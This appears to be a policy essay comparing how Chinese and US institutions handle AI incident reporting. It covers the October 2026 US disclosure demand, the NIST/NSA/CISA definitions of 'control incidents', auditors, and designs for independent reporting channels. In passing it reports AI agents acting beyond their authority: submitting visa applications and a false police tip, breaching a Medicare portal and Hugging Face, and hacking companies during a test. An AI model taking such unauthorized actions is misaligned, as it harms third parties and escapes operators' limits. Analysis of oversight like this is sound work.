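China's leaders want the country to adopt AI quickly. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and directs every region to carry it out. Some provinces have also set targets for the industry. A 2023 Guangdong plan called for a core AI industry worth more than 300 billion yuan by 2025.

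These numbers become hard targets for an official only if a superior writes them into that official's evaluation. Counties did this routinely in the 1990s, when they divided the figures in their annual plans among the townships. Some cities may well do the same with AI, but the national and provincial goals do not show how much a mayor would lose by missing them.

The duty to report comes from separate national measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other operators have four. A city government that runs its own computer system can be an operator. Most local operators report to the provincial cyberspace office, which must alert the national administration within an hour if it considers the incident "major" or worse.

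Like Guangdong's health department in 2003, that office depends more on the province's leaders than on Beijing. If it rates an incident just below "major", the one-hour deadline for reporting to Beijing doesn't apply. Local governments in Wuhan had a similar opportunity because they decided how serious a health emergency was.

The penalties are better designed than those for epidemics. Operators face heavier punishment if they delay or falsify a report and serious harm follows. But an operator that took reasonable precautions, reported on time and limited the damage may receive a lighter penalty or none. This safe harbor is broader than the one in the new disease laws, which covers only false alarms.

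On paper, then, China has a growth target for AI and penalizes officials for hiding bad news, not for the bad news itself. This is very different from the veto targets. A mayor may still expect superiors to informally punish a failure that embarrasses the province or scares off an investor, and a safe harbor cannot prevent that.

The measures also cover only harm to networks, data and the services that depend on them, so they might not apply to an AI system that wrongly cut off people's pensions while running exactly as installed. China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to report illegal content, but that requirement doesn't address this kind of failure. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reviews these and other Chinese rules for what they could contribute to emergency preparedness, and suggests extending them.

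No Chinese local government is known to have concealed an AI incident, so the argument that one would relies on underreported epidemics and falsified statistics. The pollution studies suggest a limit to this inference, because officials mostly falsified data on the one pollutant that affected their scores. If a city's evaluation counts AI adoption, officials would probably inflate adoption figures before they hid failures.

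### The American demand for disclosure

American officials do not sign growth contracts, but the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies and has made AI a national priority. Until October 2026 the administration relied on voluntary arrangements with developers. Then Anthropic told the government that its models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip.

On October 9 the leaders of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which calls this duty "not optional" but does not explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. *Trump AI directive sparks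 questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

The order came from senior officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission is one of his deputies. China's April 2003 order on SARS also came from senior officials, but inspectors and dismissals soon followed it. A developer reading the October statement could not tell what would happen if it failed to report.

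The response to Anthropic's disclosure suggested that candor might be unpleasant. Anthropic had come forward voluntarily, and the task force publicly called the episodes "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems." A State Department official was much calmer, telling Axios that staff had processed none of the applications and that nothing had compromised the department's systems. Both descriptions may be fair, but they also suited the people giving them, since the task force was criticizing a company and the State Department was answering for its own website.

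A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents, according to Hoefer. Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, so his ordinary job is to advance military technology, and a run of alarming reports could slow programs he is responsible for. Nothing suggests that this conflict of interest has influenced him, but someone with no AI program to protect would not have it.

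In November the task force turned to encouraging incident reports, though accounts differ on whose reports it wanted. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a November 12 discussion about getting banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's blog post, says the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents. The Reuters-based account is more reliable. Protecting banks that report attacks would not protect developers that report misbehavior by their own models.

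### Definitions without a duty

In October 2026, the federal standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance that is more precise than the task force's demand. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects no outsider.

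A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. The definitions are much broader than California's law, which the Hugging Face breach apparently did not trigger. They cover an agent that makes an unauthorized payment, moves machinery or breaks into a computer. They exclude actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking.

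The last three of the guidance's ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. If a developer followed all three, any one office would find it difficult to suppress a report, because the affected parties and the public would already know. But the guidance leaves developers to set their own criteria for severity and lists severity scores as a subject for future work. A company can therefore decide that an incident is minor, just as a province can under the Chinese measures.

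Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

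Auditors should make it harder for companies to hide incidents, but each company will hire its own auditor. By contrast, the survey teams that checked Chinese growth figures worked for the national statistics bureau, not for the counties. An auditor could also expose an official who ignored a report, but only if someone outside the company and the White House saw the findings.

### Who oversees the testers

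The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, is the agency best placed to judge a technical report. It is part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models, and helped write the guidance. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the center.

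In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request asking center officials to report informally to a White House office. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The center's staff now seem to have two lines of command, as Chinese health officials did. They formally answer to Commerce, but people close to the president can also give them instructions. One innocent explanation is the need for coordination. A White House official described coordination problems to The Information, and incidents that involve spies, police and visa officers do require agencies to work together. No one has shown that the center suppressed an incident report, but because it no longer publishes, it could suppress one without outsiders noticing any change.

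### Whether the White House would want silence

The administration has several reasons to play down incidents. In its October statement, it promised that America would "lead the world in Super Intelligence," and each serious incident gives Congress another argument for the binding rules that the White House has avoided. If government testers examined a model before its release, a later failure also reflects badly on them.

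So far, the administration's conduct suggests that it would pass reports on. The task force publicized Anthropic's disclosures within hours and described them in harsher terms than Anthropic or the State Department had. An administration can look tough by denouncing a company. This one has also demanded immediate disclosure, so it would be embarrassed if a reporter found that it had withheld a report.

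One episode is weak evidence, though, and this one was an easy test. The police in Philadelphia already had the false tip, no one was hurt, and Anthropic was about to publish its own account. A harder test would be an incident that only the company and the government knew about, especially one involving a model that the government had tested or was using. The White House could also publicize failures at companies it disliked and keep quiet about failures at others. To detect that, outsiders would need a record of every report the government received.

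The European Commission's AI Office has been more demanding of a company that reported to it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI notified the office of the Hugging Face breach, and that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But OpenAI is American, and the office might treat a European company differently if that company's success mattered more to European governments.

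### Congress, courts and the press

The US Congress can question officials whom the president would rather protect, and some of its members gain from uncovering a failure. Its hearings therefore encourage disclosure, whereas the annual meetings of people's congresses in China gave officials a reason to keep quiet, because their superiors wanted calm.

That incentive will grow in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect many more hearings and subpoenas. Lawmakers from both parties had already attacked Nvidia's chief executive over chips diverted to China and called the commerce secretary, whose department houses the testing center, to testify on December 17. Those hearings concern chip sales, not AI incidents, but they show that Congress can make a company and a cabinet member answer questions in public.

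Hashim and colleagues also compare three bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a failure without waiting for a report. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organizations, which would be harder for a commerce secretary to silence. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

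Courts offer a slower check, since anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. But the act exempts classified material and confidential business information, and a detailed incident report held by an intelligence agency might well contain both. Criminal cases are also unlikely to reveal much. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorized access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted without instructions.

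The press has been quicker to inform the public. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The public also learned about the testing center's new line of command from journalists. The United States has no propaganda bureau that could have stopped either story, but both depended on someone being willing to talk.

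### When an agency's own system fails

Agencies that use AI themselves have the strongest reason not to report incidents, and their duty to do so is the least clear. The federal guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test advanced agents, but adds that its practices may also apply to those that deploy them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 400 people, lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as an unresolved issue. If a government chatbot gives dangerous advice, the agency may think its supplier should report it, and the supplier may think the agency should.

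Such failures can also be hard to see. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to sort 40,000 applications a month and the system wrongly rejects 2 percent of them. Each of those 800 applicants sees only their own rejection letter and can't know about the others. Only the office has all the decisions. Sidhu and colleagues warn that even the organization running a system may miss harms spread this thinly, and that finding them can depend entirely on complaints from the people affected.

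Officials may withhold complaints, as Pan and Chen found in China when the complaints accused the officials themselves. An office may therefore be more willing to report a software fault it has just discovered than one it ignored for six months, because reporting the older fault could implicate whoever ignored it.

### What an independent channel would need

Wuhan's hospitals at first bypassed China's direct reporting system, and later needed approval from the city and the province to use it. An AI reporting channel would fail in the same way if using it were optional or if an agency's political leaders had to clear each report.

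The recipient's job also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including whether a regulator or a non-regulatory agency runs the system. Aviation's confidential reports go to NASA because pilots feared the regulator. Officials fear their own superiors, so the recipient should be someone who neither promotes AI nor depends on those who do. Congress could, for example, require that it receive a copy of every serious report at the same time as the agency.

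Sending reports to several offices at once also helps if the offices are independent. Suppose each of three offices would act on 60 percent of the bad news it received. If reports had to pass through them one after another, only 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) would get through. If all three offices received every report at once, 94 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would get through, because a report would fail only if every office ignored it. Under the federal guidance, three agencies receive reports, but all of them belong to the executive branch. If the White House could quiet all three with one instruction, they would provide little more protection than one.

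State agencies are harder for a president to quiet. Developers covered by California's law send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which answers to the governor. A governor may also want to protect the AI industry, especially in California, where much of it is based, but would rarely want to protect a president from a rival party. At present, most incidents fall below the law's high threshold for reporting.

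A reporting channel also needs to be checked against other data, because an agency that receives no reports cannot otherwise tell whether the systems are very safe or people are not reporting incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used self-driving cars as a test case. A public database built from news stories contained 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. They were added an average of 170 days late, and 57 percent of months had none. California requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it records how far the cars drive, so researchers can calculate a crash rate. Nothing comparable exists for most AI agents, but a count of the tasks they perform could serve the same purpose as miles driven.

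Reports also have to reach somebody who will act on them. After one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologized for not sharing its early findings sooner. A named office with a published address would have removed any excuse for using the general inbox, but it would not have prevented the month's delay.

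The Australian case also crossed a border, and governments have no settled practice for warning one another about such incidents. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* finds that reporting and escalation vary widely between jurisdictions, and argues that a warning must come early enough for other countries to help contain the problem. A government inclined to hide an incident at home is unlikely to announce it abroad. But agents that reach the open internet can leave traces on foreign computers, and officials at home cannot control who finds those traces, just as Hubei's officials could not control the patients who turned up in Thailand and Japan.
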